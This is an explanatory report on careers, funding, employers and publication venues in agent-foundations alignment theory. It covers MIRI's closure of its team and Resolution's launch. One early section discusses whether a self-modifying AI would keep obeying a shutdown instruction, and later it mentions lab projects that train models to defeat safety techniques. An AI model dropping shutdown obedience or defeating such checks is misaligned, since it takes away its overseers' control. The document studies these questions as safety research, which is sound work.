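# Career incentives and the supply of researchers in preparadigmatic alignment theory

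## What preparadigmatic alignment theory is and what a research career provides

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue what people intend. Alignment theory is the conceptual and mathematical part of the field, in which researchers write definitions, build formal models and prove theorems about how an AI system could behave. Empirical alignment work consists of experiments on existing AI models. It includes interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), evaluations of dangerous abilities, and new training methods. Most people in technical AI safety do empirical work, many of them at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models.

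Agent foundations is the main example of early, unsettled alignment theory. Alex Altair began working on it in 2022 as an independent researcher, without an employer. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, he describes the aim as a mathematical account of what it means to be an agent, and hopes it will do for agents what Newton's *Principia* did for moving bodies. Arb Research's annual survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), lists decision theory, abstraction and the strength of optimisation among the field's topics. The long-run hope is to design systems that stay safe when they examine and change themselves.

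Few people work on preparadigmatic alignment theory. One explanation is that it makes a poor career, in good part because of the nature of the work.

### A problem from agent foundations

If an AI system can rewrite its own code and currently obeys an instruction to shut down, under what conditions will it still obey after many rewrites?

Steve Omohundro gave a reassuring first answer in 2008. Suppose the agent chooses by a utility function u, which gives every possible future a score, and suppose u gives high scores to futures in which the agent obeys. The agent now considers replacing u with some other function v. At the moment of choice u is the only standard it has, so it compares two expected scores, both in terms of u:

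E[u | later self maximises u] ≥ E[u | later self maximises v]

The inequality holds because no later self can do better on u, on average, than one that succeeds in maximising u, so the agent has no reason to switch goals. The argument applies to any goal the agent has, good or bad. It gives the agent no reason to preserve obedience that comes from an outside constraint and is not part of u.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a theorem that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates what its modifications will do and judges the future by its current utility function. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) spells out the assumptions and shows how ordinary designs violate them. Some learning systems discover which actions work well without predicting what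 will happen, so they never evaluate a future. Others, such as Q-learning, do not predict how a modification would alter their later behaviour. A utility function learned from data might also favour the change.

Perfect optimisation is another important assumption. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) models agents that fall short of it. An agent that chooses slightly badly can become misaligned later, because a poor modification may produce a successor that chooses even worse, and alignment can then decay exponentially. Inaccurate knowledge does not cause this later misalignment.

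The problem is harder if the agent insists on proving, before it rewrites itself, that whatever its successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. So, as *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out, the agent cannot affirm the soundness of even its present reasoning, let alone its successor's.

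Researchers call this the tiling problem. A property "tiles" if each version of an agent passes it on to the next. *Embedded Agency* (2019) credits the problem's formulation to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff in 2013, and treats building a trustworthy successor and keeping one's own goals stable as essentially one problem. Also in 2013, Stuart Armstrong noticed that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he offered no positive result. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, twelve years after the problem was first stated.

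Empirical work moves at a different pace. Transformer's March 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* describes research on "model organisms", real models that researchers deliberately try to make misbehave in toy settings. They can measure whether they succeeded, try a remedy and measure again. Altair's work has no such feedback loop. He does not object to experiments, but writes that if he ran any now, it would be to look scientific.

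### What "preparadigmatic" means, and who objects to it

The word comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. For Kuhn, a paradigm is an approach that wins over a subject's practitioners because it is better than its rivals at solving a few problems they have come to regard as acute. They then share worked examples, methods and a sense of what counts as a solution. A preparadigmatic field does not yet have a paradigm. Its researchers start from different foundations and cannot settle whose results matter.

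Altair calls alignment "pre-paradigmatic" and describes agent foundations as one attempt to find a paradigm for it. His method, which suits that stage, is to test each candidate definition of optimisation against a list of cases that any definition has to handle, including a ball rolling downhill, a bottle cap that keeps water in, biological evolution and human beings.

Researchers disagree about the problems themselves. When Demski described the tiling agenda in a post titled *seeking collaborators*, a sympathetic reader asked whether the Löbian obstacle was worth the extra difficulty. The reader preferred to assume that some top level of the system never changes and to prove what one could about the rest. Other researchers doubt that this kind of theory is needed at all. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he had quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative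 alignment work; he expects current methods to be enough. Yudkowsky still fears that there will be too little time to learn from mistakes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a September 2026 paper on systems that act over many steps, lists the lack of a mathematically precise definition of alignment for such systems first among its open problems.

Some people in the field think the label "preparadigmatic" is overused. They point out that Kuhn's scheme rests on historical case studies, and they know of no study that has defined its terms precisely enough to test it. They also question the comparison with physics, because physicists without a paradigm can disagree about what an explanation is, whereas people in AI safety want roughly the same product, a powerful AI that is good for humanity, and are confused mainly about how to get it. Theories of agents may also turn out to be more like biology than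 mechanics, with much of the work remaining after everyone understands the broad picture.

Critics also object to writers who use the label "preparadigmatic" to advise newcomers to spend much of their effort explaining their own way of seeing things. The critics argue that paradigms win acceptance through results, so a theorist should find out which problems the other camps consider important and solve one of them with his or her own methods.

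These objections apply mostly to calling the whole of alignment preparadigmatic. Empirical groups already have methods that others can copy and measurements that others can repeat. Agent foundations is still preparadigmatic in the modest sense that outsiders have no agreed way to tell which problems matter or what would count as solving one. This is true whether or not Kuhn was right about the history of science, and it makes it hard to decide whether to hire, fund or promote a theorist.

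### How many people do the work

The most detailed headcount, Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that AI safety has about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs, each the work of one full-time person), with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. His estimate for 2022 was 400, including 300 in technical work. An earlier version of the technical count listed one organisation, Apart Research, twice and gave 620 active FTEs. The current version lists it once and gives 604.

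The shares below come from adding up the rows of McAleese's current table by category, using the category he assigned to each organisation. The selection leaves out several categories, including a large miscellaneous one.

| Category | Active FTEs, 2025 | Share of 604 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | 20.2% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 16.6% |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | 13.6% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1.3% |
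| Theoretical AI safety research | 4 | 0.7% |

Of the eight people in agent foundations, five are at Dovetail Research, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal. The four in the last row work at the Alignment Research Center, which does a different kind of theory. Adding back the organisations that had closed, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agent foundations team of ten, raises the share to 18 of 629, or 2.9 per cent.

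These figures are rough, because McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published output and then made what he calls an intuitive guess. One reader noticed that his figures for past years rise with each revision, and suggested that the present total might be 50 to 100 per cent too low. The figures are especially likely to undercount theorists, since a list of organisations misses most people who don't belong to one. Arb Research concede a similar bias in their own survey, which mostly picks up work that someone could already write a paper about. Even if agent foundations had three times as many people as the table shows, and every other row were correct, its share would be below 4 per cent.

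Arb's own ranges support this. Arb estimates that 1 to 10 FTEs work on tiling agents and 5 to 10 on asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a safety process would work given unlimited resources. For the routine adjustment of models' behaviour during training, it estimates more than 500, "in some sense", because it includes the teams at most labs that do this as part of making a product. That figure is close to McAleese's entire technical total, so estimates of the field's size depend heavily on who counts as a safety researcher.

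Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg column from March 2026, gives a newer figure for companies alone. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, searched public profiles and found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 119 at Anthropic, where McAleese had counted 40, but it used a much wider definition that included security staff and temporary fellows. xAI did not reply, and the other three companies called the estimates too low. The count does not separate theory from experiment, so it cannot be used to update the 1.3 per cent.

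### Five things a research career provides

A research career normally provides income, job security, a credential, colleagues and mentors, and other jobs to move to if the research fails. A chemistry lecturer, for example, can expect to keep her income for several years. She has a degree and publications that people who don't know her can evaluate, she works with colleagues, some of whom trained her, and she can take her skills to a company or another university. A field without shared standards has difficulty providing each of these.

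Income is hard to supply because funders must choose between applicants, and institutions cannot easily defend their choices when experts disagree about what good work looks like. Researchers therefore depend heavily on donors who already believe in their approach. For example, according to Demski's *understanding trust project update*, grants and donations paid for his research in 2025 and 2026, and for 2027 he opened an appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects.

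Researchers usually get several years of security on some understanding of what they will produce by when, and in this field neither they nor their backers can say. Altair declines to give time estimates and expects even incremental results to take years. Using a PhD as a comparison, he hoped to have something worth writing up as a paper by the end of the third year and a substantial body of results, possibly negative, by the sixth. He does like having no outside commitments, because he can drop a task as soon as he thinks it worthless.

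A credential is useful only if the people who award it agree on what deserves one. Mathematics provides some of that agreement in alignment theory, since any competent logician can check a proof about tiling. But the logician's approval is weak evidence that the proof's definitions capture the danger that matters. Altair wrote after his first year that he had learned a great deal and produced no notable results, which he thought normal for a doctoral student. A doctoral student, however, would have had the support of a university and the prospect of a degree.

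Mentors need methods to teach, and when each senior researcher has a different starting point, a newcomer may find nobody to learn from. Altair had no advisers or teammates, and kept himself on course with a log and periodic reviews of how he spent his time. He has since run a fellowship in the subject through Dovetail.

A theorist's chances of moving to another job depend on whether other employers recognise the skill. LinkedIn found that demand for AI safety staff as a whole had risen 91 per cent in a year, according to *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*, an October 2026 report in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. But the job advertisements it describes are for experimenters. OpenAI wanted alignment researchers to design tests of whether a model follows human intentions, and a sample project from Anthropic was to train a model to defeat safety techniques and then measure how well the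 defences hold. Altair saw no sense in training neural networks for his own research, so several years of that research would leave him with little of the record such employers ask to see.

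## Paid posts at institutes and universities

For most of its history, agent foundations had one main employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded about 25 years ago. MIRI paid a team of theorists to work on the subject alongside colleagues who understood it. It ended those posts in mid-2024, although its reserves were larger than they usually were when it asked for donations.

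### How the posts at MIRI ended

MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that the team would leave at the end of the month and its members would continue as independent researchers. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another of MIRI's leaders, had set up and backed the team. As AI advanced, both grew more pessimistic about this kind of research producing significant results in time, and they turned to other priorities. They did not blame the researchers, whose work MIRI called "stellar".

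Lack of money does not explain the decision. MIRI expected to finish 2024 with $16 million, enough for just over two years, and it dropped a planned fundraiser. The team's departure halfway through the year may have added to the reserve by cutting several salaries from the budget. But MIRI as a whole spent $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, so half a year of one team's pay can account for only a small part of the $16 million. MIRI had been scaling back its alignment research since late 2020, and by the end of 2024 its main aim was to persuade governments to suspend frontier AI research.

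MIRI's leaders considered keeping the team, either by changing what it worked on or by making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives and administers donations for a group without its own charity. The team would then have relied on donations made specifically for it, as the research group AI Impacts already did. The leaders decided that a full separation made the most sense, but the newsletter gives no detailed reasons for rejecting either alternative.

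One reader of the newsletter argued that a pause in AI development helps only if someone uses the extra time to solve the problem, and asked why MIRI would not at least sponsor people who were trying. A MIRI staff member replied that the leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, although he thought it was good that the research existed. MIRI still paid for some other alignment work.

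Another reader drafted an open letter against the decision but decided not to publish it after talking to the team. This reader had come to think that the researchers would be better off in their own institution, where they could raise money and choose their agenda without depending on leaders who had lost hope in the work. No such institution existed. The reader was helping the team look for a fiscal sponsor, and reported that the team had not yet settled on a leader or a common agenda.

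The posts had depended on the confidence of two people, Soares and Yudkowsky. When they changed their estimate of how much time was left, a group that MIRI still praised lost its salaries. Researchers at a nonprofit with a single mission can lose their posts this way even when the nonprofit is solvent and they are doing well.

### What the closure cost one researcher

Abram Demski, who works on the tiling problem, was on the team. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He had already lost much of his research time in the first half of 2024 to MIRI's discussions about the team's future, and later to applying for grants and looking for a job. He had not yet found any funding, but for the sake of his sanity he had mostly stopped worrying about it and gone back to research.

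Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to keep doing roughly the same work. He opened a page on Patreon, where supporters pay a person every month, because he preferred being paid by people who valued his research to regularly justifying it in grant applications. A reader pointed out that a full salary would take hundreds of supporters at his highest membership level. Others urged him to add more expensive levels, and someone soon signed up to pay $500.

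Demski also felt somewhat burned out by MIRI's practice of keeping some of its research private. The staff had an idea that something would happen if they made a good enough discovery, but he never knew what. He thought secrecy also slowed the work, because nobody outside could respond to it. Secrecy also hurts anyone who loses such a job, since unpublished research is of little use in an application. Demski planned to write more in public and perhaps to produce academic papers.

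MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, still listed Demski as independent in spring 2026, but by early September he had an employer again. Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that Demski and two other former members of the MIRI team, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, were joining him and Kaarel Hänni at a new nonprofit called Resolution. Resolution has taken on three of the old team of ten, about two years after they left.

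The new team is working on a theory of concepts, the conditions under which one agent can trust another, and better foundations for game theory. Gillen does not expect this work to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he ranks efforts to delay it above most technical safety research, including his own. Similar views led MIRI to close its team. He still sees value in adding to what people know about alignment, and Resolution had the money to fund the work.

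### The small employers

In 2025 and 2026, a theorist who wanted a salary could apply to a handful of other organisations, most of them so small that losing one person or one grant would be noticeable.

The Alignment Research Center, the best-known institute, had four permanent staff and up to three temporary ones, according to its 2025 job advertisement, *Researcher (expression of interest)*. The centre looks for mathematical ways to explain what a neural network is doing, so that training could reward a system for reporting its beliefs honestly. Many of its recruits start as visiting researchers for one to three months, and it expected to offer a full-time post to between a third and a half of these visitors. Only people with a research record that outsiders can assess are likely to get a full-time post straight away.

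The Alignment Research Center looks for people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, and does not require previous work on alignment. It can recruit this way because its research has reached concrete problems that a mathematician from another field can start on. Applicants first take a three-hour test of mathematical and computing puzzles. Such a test would be a much poorer guide to who could do agent foundations, where finding the right definition is a large part of the job. Even the Alignment Research Center hires irregularly, and in April 2025 it stopped hiring for about four months.

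Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that draws on algebraic geometry, to study how neural networks acquire their abilities. It was larger, and described itself that spring as a team of about 20 in Berkeley, Melbourne, London and other places (Timaeus, 2026). The team included experimenters and engineers as well as theorists, and Timaeus wanted to hire three research scientists and an engineer. New staff could choose to be employees or contractors, depending on where they lived, and contractors received 30 per cent more pay in place of benefits.

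Timaeus asked applicants for its theory posts to have a graduate degree, preferably a PhD, in mathematics, mathematical physics or theoretical computer science. Its existing staff came from fields such as algebraic geometry, Bayesian statistics and statistical physics. It also favoured people who could direct AI research assistants, a skill it compared to supervising graduate students. By that standard, a former lecturer has an advantage over someone who spent the same years working alone on grant funding.

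CORAL, the group led by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, is one of the few that pay people specifically to work on agent foundations. McAleese counted two people there. ALTER (2026), an Israeli nonprofit that mostly works on AI policy, pays Kosoy's salary on the group's behalf. British public bodies and Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, are funding her salary and research team until about the end of 2027. Her post is one of the most secure in the subject, but at the end of 2026 it had only about a year of guaranteed pay left.

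Alex Altair's group, Dovetail, has five people by McAleese's count. Altair said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that he found it much easier to take on members he already knew, because he had to investigate an applicant who was "literally a random person from the internet". A small group does not have weeks to assess each stranger, so people who already know the researchers have a better chance.

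Other theory institutes are growing or have just started. Resolution described Simplex, which studies neural networks with mathematical tools from physics, as expanding. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, aims to specify safety properties in advance and build mechanisms with guarantees that people can analyse. Its founders come from fields including cryptography. Both institutes improve a theorist's chances of finding a salaried post, but their research is not close to Demski's or Altair's.

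The frontier labs employ far more safety researchers than any of these groups, but they do hardly any theory, according to Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he co-founded Resolution. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that decades of machine learning have taught lab staff that experiments work, and that they see this confirmed all the time. He thought the labs had moved from dismissing theory to saying that they wanted it, but were not yet doing it. OpenAI has given $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research, partly to support conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the labs.

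### Resolution

Resolution, a nonprofit with its main office in Berkeley, launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Irving had been chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, and several of its alignment researchers joined him. The other founders came from Timaeus, among them Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct its research. The founders aim to have 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff two years after the launch. Even 40 is more than three times the number of alignment theorists McAleese counted, although many of Resolution's staff will be engineers and experimenters.

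The founders think the labs' experiments are unlikely to give good grounds for confidence before anyone trains the first superintelligent system. They want theory that explains when good behaviour in situations people control will carry over to situations they do not control. They do not think any single approach is very likely to succeed, so they plan to pursue many at once and expect some to fail.

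They had practical reasons for doing this in one large organisation. If superintelligence is a few years away, groups that exchange ideas every six months will do so only a few times before it arrives, whereas people in the same building can talk every day. A lab may also refuse to share an unreleased model with an organisation that has weak security, and good security is expensive for a group of five. Above all, Resolution wants to automate much of its research, using AI to prove conjectures, look for counterexamples and run experiments, which requires engineers and a lot of computing power.

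The founders had hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first. Coefficient Giving, the only initial funder, granted them $160 million. Resolution reported that the process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs.

The base grant alone would have covered all of MIRI's spending for 14 to 20 years at its 2019 to 2023 rates. It will not last Resolution nearly as long, because part of it goes to computing and Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer. The base grant also includes a small budget for grants to others, which Resolution intends to spend on good alignment research elsewhere and on shared infrastructure for the field.

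#### The share that goes to agent foundations

The launch announcement mentioned agent foundations as one topic within game theory, next to mechanism design. By the end of June, when Irving spoke to 80,000 Hours, it had become one of six initial research areas. The others were:

- learning theory, the mathematics of how systems learn from data
- scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can no longer check unaided
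- complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs
- personas, the character-like patterns in a model's behaviour
- philosophy.

Gillen's team has five members, which is between 6 and 13 per cent of the planned staff. That share could rise, because the team wants to recruit more experienced researchers soon and interns and junior staff later. Irving has said that the areas need not be the same size and that a few people can be enough for one of them. Resolution has not said in either announcement how it will divide its grant between areas, but the founders' track records suggest a focus on learning theory and scalable oversight. When 80,000 Hours asked Irving which techniques he expected to work, he named a combination of personas, learning dynamics and scalable oversight, and described agent foundations and philosophy as ways of thinking about parts of that combination.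 The founders also expect some of the deeper ideas in agent foundations to be useful on top of existing language models.

About one Resolution post in ten is probably for agent foundations, and most of the rest are for other theory, experiments, engineering and operations. Five posts is still a large addition to such a small field, but it brings in fewer than five new researchers, because Demski was already doing this research on grants. His new job gives him colleagues and a salary.

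#### Experienced researchers first

Resolution hires at several levels of seniority but does not plan to take people who still need substantial mentoring. For instance, in its September 2026 advertisement *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, Resolution asks for a PhD in a relevant subject or a record of rigorous research, and for two or three referees who can judge the applicant as a researcher. Applicants may be new to alignment if they can explain why they are changing fields. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he hoped for very strong mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists. He believes few such people have tried the problem and that a talent for definitions could carry over from their old subjects.

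Resolution wants research experience, which can come from another field. Its offer is attractive to a professor of complexity theory but much less useful to a 24-year-old who wants to learn agent foundations and has nowhere to do it.

In its launch announcement, Resolution acknowledged that a shortage of experienced people to found teams was already limiting how much money funders could spend, and that its own recruitment might make the shortage worse. It added that it might unintentionally reduce opportunities for people early in their careers. It called this unwelcome because new ideas become more valuable as AI takes over routine research, and because healthy sciences have usually depended on contact between generations. The founders asked for suggestions, such as posts like postdoctoral fellowships for younger researchers with their own agendas, and said they were talking to organisations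 that focus on training.

The grant's terms work against this good intention because part of the $52 million depends on successful hiring. The quickest way to hire an experienced alignment theorist is to take one from a smaller group, where that person may have been the only mentor. Gillen's plan for interns and junior researchers would help, but he has given no date for it.

#### Could Resolution do what MIRI did?

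In the scenario Irving considers most likely, superintelligence arrives in two to three years. A similar belief led MIRI's leaders to give up on agent foundations. When 80,000 Hours asked whether Resolution would put everything into one area if time looked very short, Irving gave several reasons for thinking it would not. Extra computing brings diminishing returns, so a successful area would leave money for the others. A week before someone trains a superintelligent system, people will probably still be arguing about how much time is left. He also wants staff to feel safe, and said that Resolution should prepare so that nobody is "snap fired" or has to scramble for somewhere else to continue their work.

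Researchers at Resolution have better protections than the MIRI team had. Resolution never asked its leaders to believe strongly in agent foundations, so it would matter less if they lost faith in it. Its research directors will also have considerable freedom to hire and to set directions. But Irving was only stating his intentions when he described this about six months ago, before the organisation had been through any crisis, and the directors all report to him. Coefficient Giving is the only funder, so Resolution would also have to reconsider its plans if Coefficient Giving changed its mind.

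### Why universities create so few of these posts

Tenured academics keep their jobs even if their university loses interest in their research, a protection that no institute in this field offers. Very few alignment theorists have tenure, partly because of how universities decide whom to hire.

A department usually cannot create a permanent post by itself. Often after a retirement or a rise in student numbers, it asks the university for a "line", which is permission and a long-term budget to employ someone. It explains which courses the new person would teach and which part of the discipline needs strengthening. A departmental committee then compares the applicants, largely by their publications and references. If the post leads to tenure, some years later experts from other universities write about the candidate's standing in the discipline. The people who make these decisions mostly have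 the same training, and they judge the candidate by the standards they know.

University departments might use different standards to judge someone who works on the tiling problem, which combines mathematical logic, decision theory and software safety. A mathematics department would want proofs that other logicians find deep, but a basic tiling result may be technically simple because much of the effort goes into definitions. Resolution argues that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Philosophers might appreciate the definitions, but their department may need someone to teach ethics. Computer scientists would look for papers at their main conferences and good prospects for research grants.

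The candidate could come second in all three departments without any of them being hostile, but some academics were hostile. David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most of his colleagues regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to what people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

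Attitudes toward safety research have changed faster than hiring. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic", and computer science departments easily find students for it. But US federal agencies still have little interest in funding alignment research, which weakens a department's case for hiring a specialist. Universities may also host events on the subject without employing anyone to work on it. In *Announcing*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications for a five-day conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, with room for about 35 people.

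Academics who enter the field tend to already hold a post they won for other work. Murfet, for example, was a tenured pure mathematician. Timaeus, before its leaders helped to found Resolution, was starting a fellows programme for tenured faculty and other senior researchers who wanted to contribute while keeping their jobs. This is a sensible way to bring in mathematical talent quickly, but a doctoral student who wants to specialise in alignment theory from the start cannot use it.

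### The Alignment Project

The largest recent attempt to interest academics in alignment is the Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI set up in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The organisers shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60. At most 7.5 per cent of all applications therefore succeeded, compared with nearly 60 per cent of those shortlisted.

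New partners have raised the total to £27 million. If the first 60 projects received all of it, the average would be £450,000. The true average is probably lower, since UK AISI planned a second round for the summer of 2026.

UK AISI lists mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the winners' fields. It does not list agent foundations. The three projects it describes in detail give an idea of the range:

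- LawZero, the nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems, including the question of what such a system should remember or forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a training method whose outcome is easier to predict.

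Bergemann and Morris come closest to agent foundations, because they model how agents respond to rules and to what they know, but they do not study whether an agent would keep its goals while rewriting itself. British public money does, however, fund agent foundations. ALTER lists UK AISI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which is also a partner in the Alignment Project, among the funders of Kosoy's group.

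For theorists' careers, the form of the awards matters as much as their subject. Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four Canadian projects in the scheme would each receive $165,000 for one year, with a possible extension. A professor can use that to pay a postdoctoral researcher and perhaps a student, but no university will create a permanent post because of it. The winners also tend to have posts already. Two of the four Canadian researchers, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, hold research chairs, according to Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where they are fellows. Bergemann and Morris have named professorships.

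The Alignment Project has therefore led established academics to do more alignment research. It could produce posts for specialists later, if those academics train students in the subject and then argue for hiring them. That would take several years and depend on continued funding.

### Should alignment become an ordinary academic field?

Supporters of a move into universities want more outsiders to examine the community's ideas. Transformer describes a field whose researchers, funders and employers often share offices, friends and homes in the Bay Area and London. Such a group can work fast because everyone knows whom to ask, but it can also mistake a shared opinion for an established fact. Some academics who work on language complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the existing literature and rediscover known methods. Other researchers have compared studies of scheming in AI with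 the ape-language experiments of 50 years ago, in which hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did.

The danger may be greater in agent foundations, because a bad definition can last for years if the only people who study it learned the subject from its author, whereas an over-interpreted experiment can fail when someone repeats it. Logicians and decision theorists outside the community would be well placed to notice such a definition. Universities also routinely train newcomers, which Resolution has decided not to do for now, and they have the public's trust. In a Pew Research Center survey, most American adults were confident that scientists act in the public interest.

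Opponents think universities are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects powerful AI within two years might not want to spend time writing papers at all. Peer review in computer science has also deteriorated, to the point where overworked reviewers hand papers to ChatGPT. Universities cannot afford to train the largest models either, because training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips.

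Most of these objections come from people who do experiments, and they have less force for theory. A three-month wait matters little to Altair, whose timetable is much closer to that of biology or astrophysics, where Transformer notes that a publishable result can take an entire six-year doctorate. A proof about tiling also doesn't need 100,000 chips. But theory will become expensive too if Resolution's founders are right to expect most of their impact to come from automated research on a scale that few mathematics departments could afford.

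The disagreement is mainly about how much time is left before superintelligence. Someone who starts a doctorate in alignment theory now will finish around 2031 or 2032 and might have tenure by 2040. If superintelligence arrives in two or three years, as Irving expects, that will be too late, and it makes sense to hire people who are already good and give them as much computing power as possible. Irving admits that it could take ten years, and hopes it will take longer. If it does, the field will need people who are now undergraduates, and somebody will have to employ them while they learn.

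## Publication venues and credentials

Most of the employers described so far want to see research that people outside alignment theory can evaluate. In an established science, publication and citation make this possible. A researcher submits a paper to a venue, meaning a journal or conference that reviews what it publishes. An editor accepts or rejects the paper on the advice of two or three reviewers who know the subject well enough to notice mistakes. Other researchers cite it if they find it useful. When its author applies for a job, the hiring committee usually includes people who could not check the result themselves, so they look at where it appeared and how often others have cited it.

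Work on a subject such as tiling can stall at any of these points. The author may not submit it anywhere, because the people most likely to care about it read an internet forum. If the author submits it, the editor may not know who could judge both the definitions and the proofs, and the few qualified people may be the author's friends or former colleagues. An accepted paper may collect few citations because so few people work on the subject, and a committee may never have heard of the venue.

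### Agent foundations at the main conferences

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, of which ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS are the most prestigious. These three accept between 20 and 30 per cent of submissions. In 2026 a team of researchers measured how much AI safety work these conferences publish. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by title and abstract. The model sorted the papers into AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities, then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics.

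The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, although the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS. The table gives totals for some topics.

| Topic | Accepted papers, 2019–2026 | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
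| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% |

Agent foundations accounts for about 1.2 per cent of the safety papers and 0.05 per cent of all accepted papers, or three or four papers a year. The conferences together accepted more than 12,000 papers in 2025.

The count covers only accepted papers and leaves out workshop papers, preprints, technical reports and forum posts, where theorists put much of their work. It also has no figures for submissions, so the low number could mean either that reviewers reject agent foundations papers or that hardly anyone submits them. The topic labels are rough because the model assigned each paper a single topic from its title and abstract alone. Some theory is probably under other headings, such as scalable oversight. But even adding all 45 papers on multi-agent safety to the 27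 would raise the share to only 3.1 per cent.

The 1.2 per cent is close to the 1.3 per cent of technical safety staff who work on agent foundations in McAleese's headcount, so theorists appear to get papers into these conferences about as often as other safety researchers do. However, the team could connect only about 600 of the safety papers to a safety organisation or funder on its list. Many of the 27 may be by academics whom McAleese did not count. If so, the theorists he did count publish there less often than the comparison suggests.

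A subject can also have few conference papers and still offer good careers. The count includes only five papers on model organisms and nine on control, which is research on limiting the harm a model could do even if it is misaligned. Frontier labs work on both subjects, so someone there can judge an applicant's code and results directly. Because the labs do hardly any theory, few of them have anyone who could judge a paper on tiling, so a theorist needs an outside credential more than an experimenter does.

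### Venues outside machine learning

Several older venues publish this kind of work when the author presents it as a contribution to the venue's discipline. In 2019 the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited computing power, which bears on whether two programs that can read each other's source code will cooperate. Caspar Oesterheld published a related result the same year in *Theory and Decision*, a journal that covers game theory. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues presented work on uncertainty about logical facts at TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge. The *Journal of Philosophy* published a paper on decision theory by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares in 2020.

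A committee in the right department will recognise these venues, so a theorist with a suitable result can publish it where it will count. But a paper whose main contribution is a better definition of a trustworthy successor may contain little that a logic journal would publish. The organisers of the Alignment Journal, a new venue for alignment theory, argue that traditional journals often don't know the alignment literature or the problems behind it, and that they are slow, expensive and conservative.

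Learning theory conferences are more accommodating of long papers than most machine learning conferences. Algorithmic Learning Theory's *Submission instructions* for its October 2026 deadline set no page limit and require authors to include all their proofs, although reviewers may stop reading after the first 12 pages. This would suit some of Vanessa Kosoy's research on guarantees about how agents learn. The instructions also create a small obstacle for independent researchers by requiring submission through OpenReview. The website activates a new account automatically if the author has an institutional email address, but anyone else may have to wait up to two weeks for a moderator.

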